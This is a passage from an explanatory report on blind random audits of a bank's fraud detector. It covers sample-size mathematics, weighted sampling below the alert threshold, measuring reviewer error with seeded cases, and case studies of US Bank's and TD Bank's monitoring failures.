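Caps, delays and label histories make a detector harder to mislead, but they don't measure how much fraud it misses. To measure that, a bank has to look for fraud among the payments that raised no alert. In a blind audit sample, reviewers judge randomly drawn payments without seeing the detector's score or any earlier verdict. The main obstacle is that fraud is rare among payments without an alert. At the example bank, about 1 in 5,000 of them is fraudulent, so a sample of a few hundred will usually contain no fraud, whether or not the detector has been poisoned.

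### Why checking alerts is not enough

If the example bank's investigators judged all 10,000 alerts perfectly, they would know exactly how many frauds the detector caught, but would still have no upper limit on how many it missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for any filter that decides which items people will review, such as a search that selects documents for a lawsuit. They compare the real situation with an imaginary one in which the selected items have the same labels but every unselected item is relevant. Any calculation based on those labels gives the same answer in both situations, so an upper limit that always holds must also hold in the imaginary one. For the bank, this means the limit must allow for all 990,000 payments without an alert being fraudulent.

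Nobody would believe that, but the bank's reasons for rejecting it come from other evidence, such as the size of its losses. Disputes supply labels for some payments without an alert, which sets a minimum for the number of missed frauds. If cardholders report 50 missed frauds, the detector missed at least 50. Disputes don't set a maximum, because the same argument applies to the payments that nobody disputed.

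In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) describes a language model that labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. Judged by the text of the advertisements, about 95% of its "remote" labels were right, but it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. A reviewer who read only the advertisements it flagged would have seen the high accuracy but not the missed jobs.

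Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a minimum size for an audit. Suppose the audit has to rule out $m$ or more missed frauds among $N_0$ payments without an alert. Let $\delta$ be the chance that it wrongly gives the all-clear when there are $m$ or more, and $\beta$ the chance that it fails to give the all-clear when there are none. When there are none, the audit must examine on average at least

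$$(1 - \beta - \delta)\,\frac{N_0}{m}$$

of those payments. To rule out 500 missed frauds at the example bank, with both chances at 5%, that is about 1,780 payments. A simple random sample that finds no fraud needs about 5,910. Even an auditor who chose each case in the light of the previous ones could therefore save at most about 70% of the work. To do better, the auditor has to assume something about where the missed fraud is.

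### Drawing and judging the cases

A bank could run the audit in these steps:

1. Fix the detector version, the threshold and the audit rules before anyone sees an audit verdict.
2. Have someone outside the detection team draw payments at random from a complete log of those without an alert, and record each payment's chance of selection.
3. Remove the score, any earlier verdict and the reason for selection from each case file, then mix the cases with ordinary alerts.
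4. Have a reviewer investigate each case and record it as fraudulent, legitimate or undetermined.
5. Give a random share of the cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict.
6. Add seeded cases, which are test events with a known true verdict, without announcing them.
7. Calculate the missed-fraud rate from the verdicts, the recorded chances of selection and the reviewers' error rates.

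The detection team shouldn't draw the sample, because it has an interest in the result and a dishonest investigator could steer the draw away from wrongly closed alerts. Closed alerts need a separate random check, since the main sample covers only payments without an alert. The log should come from the payment system, because the detector's own records may leave out whole groups of customers. Fraud could easily go undetected among customers on an exemption list like Rabobank's, so the draw has to include them.

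Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the bank finalizes the detector before the audit. If the bank then retrains the detector on the frauds the audit finds, it has to draw a fresh sample to measure the new version's recall.

A reviewer who sees a low score may look less carefully, so the score should be hidden. The evidence for this is indirect. In Farahat's audit of job advertisements, one person read 200 of them with the salary visible and later reread them without it. The "remote" verdicts rose with pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible. Farahat calls the difference suggestive but not conclusive, and a salary isn't a fraud score. Hiding too much can also remove evidence the reviewer needs. Deleting every sentence that mentioned pay would have removed the evidence about remote work from 6–12% of the advertisements. A bank should likewise hide the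 score but let reviewers see the payment details it was based on.

Those details are often not enough to decide a case. If a poisoned detector has learned to treat a certain kind of payment as normal, a reviewer with the same information may well agree. The reviewer needs outside evidence, usually from a call to the cardholder. Calls take time, annoy customers and sometimes go unanswered. Farahat recommends recording unresolved cases as undetermined, then calculating the result under two opposite assumptions about them. This works poorly when fraud is rare. If 30 of 6,000 cases remained undetermined, the missed-fraud rate could be anything up to 0.5%, or 25 times the true rate at the example bank. Reviewers would have to keep investigating until very few cases remained undetermined.

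### How many cases are enough

If a share $m$ of the payments without an alert is fraudulent, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn cases include at least one fraud is

$$1 - (1-m)^n.$$

The table shows how many cases give a 95% chance. A useful shortcut is $3/m$.

| Missed-fraud rate | Missed frauds a month at the example bank | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | about 200 | about 15,000 |
| 0.05% | about 500 | about 6,000 |
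| 0.1% | 990 | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 299 |

The first two rows show the bank before and after the attack described earlier, in which true recall fell from 80% to 50% while measured recall rose slightly. A sample of 6,000 would very probably include a fraud after the attack, but it would also have about a 70% chance of including one before the attack, so finding one fraud is only weak evidence of an attack.

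Finding none is more informative. The bank could then be 95% confident that the detector had missed no more than about 494 frauds that month. With 800 caught, recall would be at least

$$\frac{800}{800 + 494} \approx 62\%.$$

If the sample contained one fraud, the limit would rise to about 783 missed frauds and the guaranteed recall would fall to 51%, assuming that the investigators judged the 800 caught frauds correctly. Results based on so few finds are always this sensitive to one more. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, an auditor checks 300 of 70,000 excluded sentences. The upper limit on missed relevant sentences is 853 if the auditor finds none, 1,287 after one and 1,668 after two.

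To detect the attack reliably, the bank needs enough cases to tell the two rates apart. For two periods with missed-fraud rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number of cases in each period is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.02% and 0.05%, the bank needs about 61,000 cases in each period. It would expect to find about 12 frauds in the first sample and 31 in the second.

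A sample of 61,000 is six times the number of alerts the bank investigates in a month. The bank could spread the sample over a year, at about 5,100 a month, but it would then have to compare one year with the next, so a poisoned detector might run for most of a year before the audit revealed it.

### Sampling more heavily just below the threshold

Missed fraud is probably concentrated just below the alert threshold, because an adversary who works near the threshold produces payments that score there. Suppose a band of scores just below the threshold holds 2% of the payments without an alert but 80% of the missed fraud. The fraud rate within the band is then 40 times the overall rate, or 0.8% before the attack and 2% after it. The same formula applied to the band gives about 1,500 cases per period. The bank still expects to find about 12 frauds in the sample from before the attack and 30 in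 the sample from after it, but it examines far fewer honest payments.

To estimate the total, the bank has to correct for having sampled the band more heavily. It counts each fraud it finds as $1/\pi_i$ frauds, where $\pi_i$ was that payment's chance of selection:

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Here $S$ is the sample, and $y_i$ is 1 if reviewers judged payment $i$ fraudulent and 0 otherwise. The table shows a possible audit after the attack, with 1,500 payments from the band and 4,500 drawn uniformly from all payments below it.

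| | Band | Below the band |
|---|---|---|
| Payments without an alert | 19,800 | 970,200 |
| Cases reviewed | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Payments represented by each case | 13.2 | 215.6 |
| Frauds found | 30 | 1 |
| Estimated missed frauds | 396 | 216 |

The estimated total is 612, against a true figure of 500. Without weights, 31 frauds in 6,000 cases would suggest more than 5,000.

The single fraud from below the band accounts for over a third of the estimate, and without it the total would have been 396. Farahat had the same difficulty with the job advertisements, where one reading could represent 300 records. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is about 160 frauds for this design. Most of it comes from below the band, even though only a fifth of the missed fraud is there. A uniform sample of 6,000 would have a standard error of about 290, so concentrating on the band still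 reduces the error by almost half.

Neyman allocation, a standard rule for dividing the cases, makes each group's sample size proportional to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $N_h$ is the group's size and $p_h$ its fraud rate. In this example the rule would put about 22% of the cases in the band, close to the 25% in the table. The bank doesn't know the fraud rates, so it has to estimate them from a smaller pilot sample. If the pilot finds no fraud below the band, the rule would assign no further cases there. Farahat avoids this by using $3/n$ as the error rate for any group where a pilot of $n$ cases found no errors.

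The bank needs to keep the uniform part of the sample, even if every fraud found so far was in the band. Without it, payments below the band would have no chance of selection, and the bank couldn't use the audit to estimate an upper limit on the fraud among them. An adversary who knew where the band was could also move below it.

Successful poisoning can push fraud out of the band even if the adversary's behaviour doesn't change. In an earlier example, false labels lowered one region's score to 0.06, far below the alert threshold of 0.20. An audit of only the band would then find less fraud than before, and the bank might conclude that the detector had improved. If all 500 missed frauds were below the band, the 4,500 uniformly sampled cases would have about a 90% chance of including at least one.

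The bank could also sample more heavily from payments that an older stored version of the detector would have flagged. This would help find regions where retraining has lowered the scores, if the older version predates the poisoning. The same weighting works as long as every payment keeps some known chance of selection.

### Measuring the reviewers' errors

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's main results assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Real reviewers will miss some frauds and wrongly call some honest payments fraudulent. If they recognise a share $s$ of frauds and wrongly condemn a share $f$ of honest payments, the rate they report is

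$$q = s\,m + f\,(1-m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

When fraud is this rare, even a tiny $f$ can produce more false findings than there are real frauds. If reviewers wrongly label one legitimate payment in a thousand as fraudulent, a uniform sample of 6,000 cases will produce about six false findings. Before the attack, it would contain only about one real fraud. The bank should therefore have a second person thoroughly investigate every "fraudulent" verdict, which takes little work because there are so few.

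Missed frauds are harder to correct, because they are hidden among thousands of "legitimate" verdicts. The bank can estimate the share that reviewers catch by adding known frauds to their work. Suppose it adds 100 and they recognise 80. If a second check has removed the cases wrongly marked as fraud, the bank can divide the earlier estimate of 612 missed frauds by 0.80, which gives 765. With only 100 seeded cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, so the corrected estimate could range from about 700 to 860, even before accounting for sampling error in the original 612.

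The bank can create seeded frauds from its own confirmed cases by changing the names and dates. Somebody has already caught or reported these cases, so they are probably easier to recognise than the frauds the bank has missed. If so, the corrected estimate will still be too low. The bank could ask specialists to construct harder cases, although these may not resemble real fraud. A convincing case also needs a cardholder who can answer the reviewer's call, so the bank would need volunteers with real accounts.

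Reviewers may behave differently if they suspect a test. A hundred seeded frauds would stand out in a separate pile of 6,000 audit cases that should contain about one fraud, but they would be much less noticeable among the bank's ordinary alerts, which include 800 frauds a month. The bank must also mark seeded cases in its label history and keep them out of the training data so that they don't become false examples. It can also use them to test the detector by measuring what share raises an alert, but only for the kinds of fraud it thought to include.

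A second independent review can also help estimate how many frauds were missed. Suppose two reviewers judge the same cases and each finds 24 frauds, 20 of them the same. Each found 20 of the other's 24, so if their mistakes are independent, the sample probably contains about $24 \times 24 / 20 \approx 29$ frauds. They found 28 between them, so they may both have missed one. However, a fraud that looks ordinary to one reviewer will often look ordinary to the other, which makes this estimate too low. Using seeded cases avoids the need for independence, but the seeded frauds must be realistic.

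### From past audits to today's payments

Even a perfect audit describes the past. By Deng's proof, described earlier, the records would look the same whether the payments approved today were all legitimate or all fraudulent, so the bank has to add an assumption about how fast the risk can change. In Deng's framework, every payment has a known random chance of an audit, whatever its score. The bank chooses a window of past audits before looking at their verdicts, and calculates an upper limit $U$ on the fraud rate among payments below a given score. It then adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. The system may approve those payments automatically only if

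$$U + L\,a \le \alpha,$$

where $a$ is the average age of the audited payments, $L$ is the fastest rise in risk per period that the bank is willing to assume, and $\alpha$ is the highest fraud rate it will accept. Otherwise the payments go to analysts.

For one day of online payments, the evidence was 6,643 audits, on average 15.2 days old, which had found 85 frauds. The upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.906%, which was 0.094 percentage points below the accepted rate of 2%. With no allowance for change in the fraud rate, the system could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments automatically. The approval would have failed if the bank had assumed that the rate could rise by more than about 0.006 points a day. Of the approved payments, 1.48% turned out to be fraudulent.

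The next table shows the average share of transactions that the framework automated in three public datasets. The allowance is a percentage of the accepted fraud rate for each period. A period is a day for online payments, an hour for card payments and a longer time step for Bitcoin, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

| Assumed rise in risk per period | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
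|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% of the limit | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Analysts still had to review 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of transactions in the first row, because they also had to audit some of the automated ones. More auditing can reduce their total work. In one set of tests on the online payments, analysts reviewed 27.0% of transactions at an audit rate of 5% but 23.2% at 10%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. At an audit rate of 30%, their share rose to 37.6%.

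All of these audits were simulations. The public datasets contain no real audits or analyst decisions, so Deng drew payments at random and, after a set delay, revealed the labels already in the data. Such an audit can't find fraud that the dataset records as legitimate, and finding that fraud is the purpose of a real blind audit. The accepted fraud rate for the online payments was 2%, about 100 times the missed-fraud rate at the example bank. When Deng lowered it to 0.1%, the framework automated none of these payments.

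Choosing $L$ is the hardest part. Deng tested different choices of $L$ when the true risk was slightly above the accepted rate. When $L$ allowed for no change, the framework wrongly permitted automation in up to 99.96% of runs. Allowing for half the true change reduced this to 61%, and the correct allowance reduced it to 4%. Past audits were too sparse to suggest a useful value. The assumption is also weakest against an adversary, who can wait until the system approves a range of scores automatically and then send many more frauds through it. A bank's history shows only how quickly earlier fraudsters changed their behaviour, and a new fraudster may change faster.

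### Investigating some low scores every day

Random checks can also improve the detector's training data. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Suppose a model gives one kind of claim a 5% chance of fraud and another kind 1%, when the true rate for the second kind is 8%. The insurer will keep investigating the first kind and never collect the evidence that would correct the 1% estimate. If all the investigated claims look alike, the insurer also can't learn which of their characteristics predict fraud.

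Their alternative selects claims at random, with a probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. If the two kinds of claim are equally common, a sixth of the investigations, or about 100 out of 600, now go to the second kind. Those 100 would uncover about eight frauds instead of the one that the model predicts. The insurer finds less fraud at first if its model was right, but it can now learn of mistakes in the model.

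In simulations, the random strategy appeared to learn the correct model, whereas always choosing the highest-scoring claims could fail to. Revelas and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, when a strategy will succeed. They do prove that the insurer can update its model with the usual formulas, as if it had chosen claims uniformly at random, as long as the selection depends only on what it has already observed. But they assume that the relation between a claim's characteristics and fraud stays fixed, which would not hold if a fraudster learned from earlier investigations.

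Proportional selection also gives little protection against poisoning that has already succeeded. A payment with a score of 0.18 would be 900 times as likely to be investigated as one with a score of 0.0002. If false labels have pushed a kind of fraud down to the lower score, investigators will hardly ever see it. Every payment therefore needs a minimum chance of investigation, which the uniform part of the audit provides.

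In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) use such a minimum to adjust the threshold itself. An AI system proposes decisions, each with a confidence score. An expert checks every decision below a confidence threshold and a random share $\gamma$ of the rest. They aim to keep the share of the system's errors that go unchecked close to a target $\alpha$. If the system proposes to approve every payment, its errors are the frauds, and a target of 20% means a recall of 80%.

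Each error that an expert finds moves the threshold. An error found below it lowers the threshold by $\eta\alpha$, where $\eta$ is a chosen step size. One found in a random check above it raises the threshold by

$$\eta\,\frac{1-\gamma-\alpha}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 2\%$ and $\alpha = 20\%$, the upward step is 195 times as large as the downward one, mostly because each error found in a random check counts as 50 errors, the same weighting as in the audit estimate.

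Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of unchecked errors differs from the target by at most $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)$ divided by the expected number of errors. Unlike Deng, they need no assumption about how fast the risk can change. Their guarantee holds even against an adversary who adapts to earlier checks, because it concerns the average over the whole run, whereas Deng's concerns the payments the system is about to approve. A fraudster could still get many payments through in one week before the threshold adjusted.

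The guarantee is also weak when errors are rare, as Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.001 and the example bank's 12,000 frauds a year, recall could still differ from its target by almost 9 percentage points after a year. A step size of 0.01 would reduce this gap to about 1 point. But a single fraud found in a random check would then raise a threshold of 0.80 to 1.19, above any possible confidence score. The bank would have to investigate every payment until it found about 95 more frauds, which would take roughly 95,000 investigations.

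Gibbs and colleagues developed a more efficient method and a different error measure for cases where errors are rare. They tested their methods on harmful requests to language models, text annotation and data labelling, but not on fraud. They also assume that the expert is always right and gives a verdict before the next decision, whereas a bank may wait days for a cardholder to return a call.

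## Blind audits in finance and security, and their limits

Banks have sampled activity below their alert thresholds for years, mostly to look for money laundering. Tax authorities, airports and forensic laboratories run similar checks. Few of these programmes have every feature of the blind audit described above, and one bank ended its programme because the results were bad.

### Testing below the alert limit

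US Bank, which capped its alerts to suit its staffing, also ran what it called below-threshold testing. Its staff investigated a limited number of transactions that fell outside the alert limits to see whether the limits should change. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, staff regularly found that the bank should have filed suspicious activity reports on more than 25% of the transactions tested, and as many as 80%.

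Prosecutors don't say whether the investigators knew where the cases came from, so the tests may not have been blind. Even a crude test works at rates this high, because a random sample of 20 would almost certainly contain a reportable transaction. Finding payment fraud at the example bank, by contrast, takes thousands of cases.

In a December 2009 memo, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could easily argue that the test results called for more investigations. Employees repeatedly asked for more staff and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing instead. FinCEN (2020) cites the decision to stop testing among the bank's wilful violations.

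The bank later re-examined six months of activity from before it fixed its monitoring. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. That rate is lower than in the tests, perhaps because the tests used transactions just below the limits. US Bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank owed FinCEN a further $70 million.

### TD Bank's untested thresholds

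TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in October 2024, did test its thresholds, but mainly for false alarms. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how the bank's early reviews concentrated on the share of alerts that led to a suspicious activity report. (TD Bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of the order.)

The share of alerts that are fraudulent can rise while the detector catches less fraud. Suppose the example bank raises its threshold, so that alerts fall from 10,000 to 5,000 and the frauds among them from 800 to 700. The share rises from 8% to 14%, but recall falls from 80% to 70%. In 2017, a review of TD Bank's model recommended paying attention to what the system missed as well as to false alarms. In 2020, internal auditors found that half of the mandatory reviews of the bank's detection rules had been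 outstanding for three years.

Some of TD Bank's alert thresholds were unlikely to work. One rule raised an alert when a personal account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. From 2020 the bank applied it to Zelle, a person-to-person payment service that limited customers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days. A single sender could therefore trigger the alert only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. TD Bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from such rules, although its customers made about 300 million Zelle transactions between 2017 and 2023.

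A sample from just below the thresholds would have exposed the problem with Zelle but missed a larger one. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* states that 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. These transactions had no score, so no sample based on scores could include them. TD Bank's own annual assessments wrongly listed domestic electronic transfers as covered because nobody had tested which transactions the system read. Executives learned how large the gap was in 2023, when staff compared the old system with its replacement.

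The bank also ignored the results of a small sample it did take. In 2019 it found 1.6 million customers whom it had never scored for risk, and the sample suggested more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. A committee of senior executives recommended against any work specific to these customers, partly because it would compete with other projects.

### What supervisors require

New York comes closest to requiring tests of this kind. Its Department of Financial Services issued Part 504, *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, after investigations of the institutions it regulates. The rule, as published by Justia, requires these institutions to test their monitoring before and after they introduce it, and to keep analysing whether their threshold values are still relevant. They must also document, for the state's inspectors, any area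 that needs material improvement and what they are doing about it.

*AML Compliance and NYDFS Part 504 Certification* (Jacobs and Mazullo, 2024) explains that the board or a senior officer must certify compliance by April 15 each year. Part 504 doesn't mention sampling below the threshold or hiding anything from the reviewers, and it appears not to have changed in 2025 or 2026. It covers only institutions regulated by New York, which excludes nationally chartered banks such as US Bank and TD Bank.

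Federal guidance has become less demanding. On April 17, 2026, the three main bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from relying on a faulty model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the 2011 guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes. A bank can do this for payments that raised no alert only by investigating some of them, but the guidance doesn't say so. It warns that the people who build models and the people who check them may have conflicting incentives. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations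 of law.

The guidance excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, and a plain $10,000 threshold might well be one. Orman, Fingerson and Leiter (2026), consultants at an accounting firm, think most anti-money-laundering systems still qualify as models. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover language-model software that closes alerts. The regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

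### Letting some blocked payments through

A company that blocks suspicious payments can't tell which of them were legitimate. Michael Manapat, then at the payments company Stripe, described a remedy in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. The company lets through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, then waits to see which ones cardholders dispute. To limit losses, it can release fewer of the payments with the highest fraud scores, as long as it records each payment's chance of release and weights the results accordingly.

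Suppose the example bank blocks the 10,000 payments that raise an alert, except for a random 2%. Of the 200 it releases, about 184 are honest and 16 are fraudulent. Each represents 50 payments that raised an alert, so the bank correctly estimates that it stops about 9,200 honest payments a month. This sample can't be used to estimate the 200 frauds among the 990,000 payments that raised no alert, so the bank has to sample those payments as well.

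The bank also labels released payments legitimate by default. If cardholders report only a quarter of the 16 frauds, the bank counts 196 honest payments instead of 184 and concludes that 98% of its alerts are false, when 92% are. It might then raise the threshold. If it also used the weights in training, the 12 unreported frauds would count as 600 examples of legitimate spending. The bank can avoid both errors by contacting the customers behind all 200 released payments, which takes much less work than auditing accepted ones.

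### Random tax audits

The US tax authority selects most returns for audit because something about them looks wrong, but it also examines a random sample through its National Research Program. In the late 2000s the sample was roughly 14,000 individual returns a year. The authority uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formula that scores returns for its ordinary audits. These random audits are not blind, because both the taxpayer and the examiner know about them.

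A random audit takes up as much of an honest taxpayer's time as a dishonest one's, and this burden nearly ended the practice. In 1995 the authority cancelled a planned round of more than 150,000 audits after budget cuts and complaints about the burden. It had no new random sample of individual returns for the years between 1988 and 2001, and its scoring formula grew steadily more out of date.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023) tried to use the same audits to recover revenue and estimate total unpaid tax. Their method groups returns by the amount of unpaid tax a model predicts, then selects returns at random within each group, taking more from groups with higher expected recoveries. Every return has some chance of selection, so the results can still give an unbiased estimate of total unpaid tax. In simulations on past random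 audits, the method recovered amounts comparable to those from methods focused on revenue. A bank could combine its alerts and its audit sample in the same way, though its frauds are far rarer than errors on tax returns.

### Test images and blind forensic cases

Airports use seeded cases to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener must flag it. Screeners know this happens but not when, and the software reveals each test as soon as they have decided about the bag. The authorities generally keep the results secret.

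In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fraud is rarer still in a uniform audit sample, at about one case in 5,000, so reviewers may miss much of it simply because they rarely see any. Mixing in ordinary alerts and seeded cases should help, but the measured error rate then applies only to the mixture, not to audit cases reviewed on their own.

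Seeded images also test only the step where the software inserts them. In 2015, news reports said that undercover investigators had carried weapons or fake explosives through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered body scanners and searches as well as X-rays. A bank could similarly have volunteers make realistic test payments from real accounts. The payments would pass through its automatic checks, detector and investigators in turn.

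The Houston Forensic Science Center disguises test samples as ordinary police evidence. Its analysts know that the programme exists but not which cases are tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that analysts completed 901 such samples between 2015 and 2018 and recognised 51 of them as tests. An organisation can therefore hide tests from experts, at least if it prepares the paperwork and packaging carefully.

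In the laboratory's firearms cases up to mid-2021, examiners made no wrong identifications or exclusions, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite true answer. A fraud audit with a similar share of undetermined cases would be useless, because those cases would vastly outnumber the frauds. For comparison, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 fingerprint examiners who knew they were taking part in a study. The examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the prints that came from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5% of those from the same person.

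### Fraud built to look normal

A reviewer may not recognise a fraud designed to look normal. This matters most when the reviewers' error rate changes between audits. Suppose the example bank's detector misses 200 frauds a month before an attack, and reviewers would recognise 80% of them. After the attack it misses 500 a month, but these are better disguised and reviewers would recognise only 32%. Even a very large audit would give an estimate of about 160 missed frauds a month both before and after the attack. Seeded cases would correct the estimate only if they included the new disguise.

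Random audits can miss well-hidden misconduct. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) compared random tax audits with information from other enforcement work and found that the audits had missed most of the sophisticated evasion through tax havens and privately held businesses. It estimates that the top 1% of earners fail to report more than 20% of their true income, including about 6 percentage points that the audits don't detect. The examiners had the legal power to demand documents, which a bank's reviewer lacks.

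The best response is to ask the customer whether they made the payment. A thief who has taken over an account may imitate the owner's spending perfectly, but the owner can still deny making the payment. The bank has to use contact details that it recorded well before the payment, since the thief may have changed the phone number. Asking works less well with scam victims, who may still believe the scammer's story. Asking again after a month or two should identify some who have since realised they were deceived, but it delays the verdict.

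Contacting the customer doesn't work when the customer is the criminal. A money launderer or somebody who opened an account with an invented identity will confirm every payment. The bank can ask for invoices or check whether a business exists, but well-prepared criminals can supply documents too. A single bank probably has no good way to verify payments between such accounts. Comparing records with other banks or with the police may reveal the network later. Until then, a blind audit estimates only the fraud that somebody can recognise.

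### Schedules, large frauds and pressure on auditors

If a bank audits the first week of every month, an adversary who learns this can pause for that week. The bank can prevent this by sampling from the whole month after the payments have happened. It doesn't have to hide the sampling rate, because the adversary can't tell which payments will be picked. But it must hide which cases it has selected or seeded, especially from investigators whose closed alerts are under review. A fraudster who gets a call about a sampled payment will learn that it was picked, but by then the sample is complete.

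An adversary who knows the rate can still commit fewer, larger frauds. An audit that draws 6,000 cases from 990,000 payments has about a 7% chance of picking at least one of twelve large frauds. A count of cases can also understate the money lost. In Deng's simulations, fraud's share of the money in automatically approved card payments was about three times its share of the payments. The bank can give larger payments a higher chance of selection and correct for it with the usual weights, but this leaves fewer cases for small payments, which a patient adversary may be using.

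Auditors also face pressure from their own employers. US Bank's testers apparently did their job, but managers who disliked the results ended the tests. Bank officials hid the staffing limits from the regulator, and one employee left references to them out of a meeting's minutes. At TD Bank, a senior manager asked for a more positive description of the monitoring system in a critical strategy paper.

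The usual remedy is to have the audit team report to the board's audit committee, so that the detection team can't change the findings or cancel the next round. This protects the findings but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. TD Bank's internal auditors reported in 2018 that its rules didn't cover every country it considered high-risk. Managers then approved only changes that wouldn't increase the number of false alarms, so they could remove countries but not add any.

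A bank could decide in advance how it will respond to a bad audit result, such as by lowering the threshold, adding investigators or returning to an older model. It could also send every result directly to its regulator. But current federal guidance doesn't require either step, and the board can change its own policy, so a purely internal arrangement won't reliably stop senior managers from avoiding results they would prefer not to know.

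### Verdicts that arrive late

A bank that retrains every night and waits 30 days for verdicts will have replaced the audited detector thirty times by the time they arrive. Delay also weakens the evidence. In Deng's simulations on Bitcoin transactions, with a fifth of the transactions audited, the framework automated 75.3% of decisions when verdicts arrived immediately and 42.4% when they took seven time steps.

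The bank can partly get around this by scoring last month's audited payments with tonight's model. If the March detector caught 45 of the 60 frauds that earlier audits had confirmed and tonight's version catches 30, retraining has probably made the detector worse, and the bank can see this without waiting for new verdicts. The bank must keep these cases out of the training data and store each payment's features, such as the customer's average spending, as they stood at the time. The old cases can't reveal a kind of fraud that began last week, so the bank has to wait for somebody to investigate or complain.

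### Who bears the cost

Auditing 6,000 payments a month, at 15 minutes each, takes 1,500 hours, roughly the work of ten full-time investigators. After the attack described earlier, the audit would find about three frauds, or one for every 2,000 calls. The bank would have to justify the audit by the estimate of recall it provides and any decision that estimate changes, because the audit catches too few frauds to justify the work.

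The workload is also uneven. For the card payments in Deng's study, 40.8% of the periods required analysts to review more than half of the transactions. Unless a bank plans for the busiest periods, its investigators may start closing cases without reading them, which would add to the false labels the audit is meant to find.

Audit calls take customers' time and can worry them. A call about a genuine purchase can itself look like a scam, so the bank would do better to ask through its app or let customers call back on the number printed on their card. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold also sends most of the calls to honest people whose spending resembles fraud, and some of them will be called repeatedly. A cap on calls per customer would help, but an adversary could then use an account more freely once it had reached the cap. The bank can reduce the burden by auditing less, but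 it then learns less. The bank has to judge how many honest customers to trouble for a given gain in certainty, because statistics can't settle that question.

### Telling an attack from ordinary decline

Suppose all of this works, and the audit finds that missed fraud has risen from 200 to 500 a month. The detector's performance has fallen, but the audit doesn't show that anyone poisoned its training data. Fraudsters may have found a new method, honest customers may have changed their habits, or a software update may have cut off one of the detector's inputs.

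The stored models and label history described earlier can narrow this down. If a version from before the decline also misses the newly found frauds, retraining didn't create the problem, and the cause is probably a new kind of fraud or a long-standing blind spot. If the old version catches them, the problem is in the new one, and the bank can retrain it without a suspect group of labels, such as one investigator's verdicts or the default labels on one group of accounts. If the model recovers, those labels probably caused the decline, though the bank should also remove random groups of the same size to see how much the results vary by chance.

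Even then, the wrong labels may be ordinary default labels that nobody intended as poison. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as payment amounts that rise just after each retraining across accounts that share a device, or payments from a customer to the investigator who cleared the alerts. An audit sample with only about 30 frauds could easily show such a pattern by chance, so the bank would have to check all the payments on the linked accounts.

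The TD Bank case shows why auditors should not infer an attack from a blind spot. FinCEN traced the gaps in the bank's monitoring mainly to budgets, postponed upgrades and rules that managers had switched off years earlier. The bank's investigators knew that criminals favoured it, and an auditor who saw only the missed transactions might have suspected that somebody had tampered with the monitoring.
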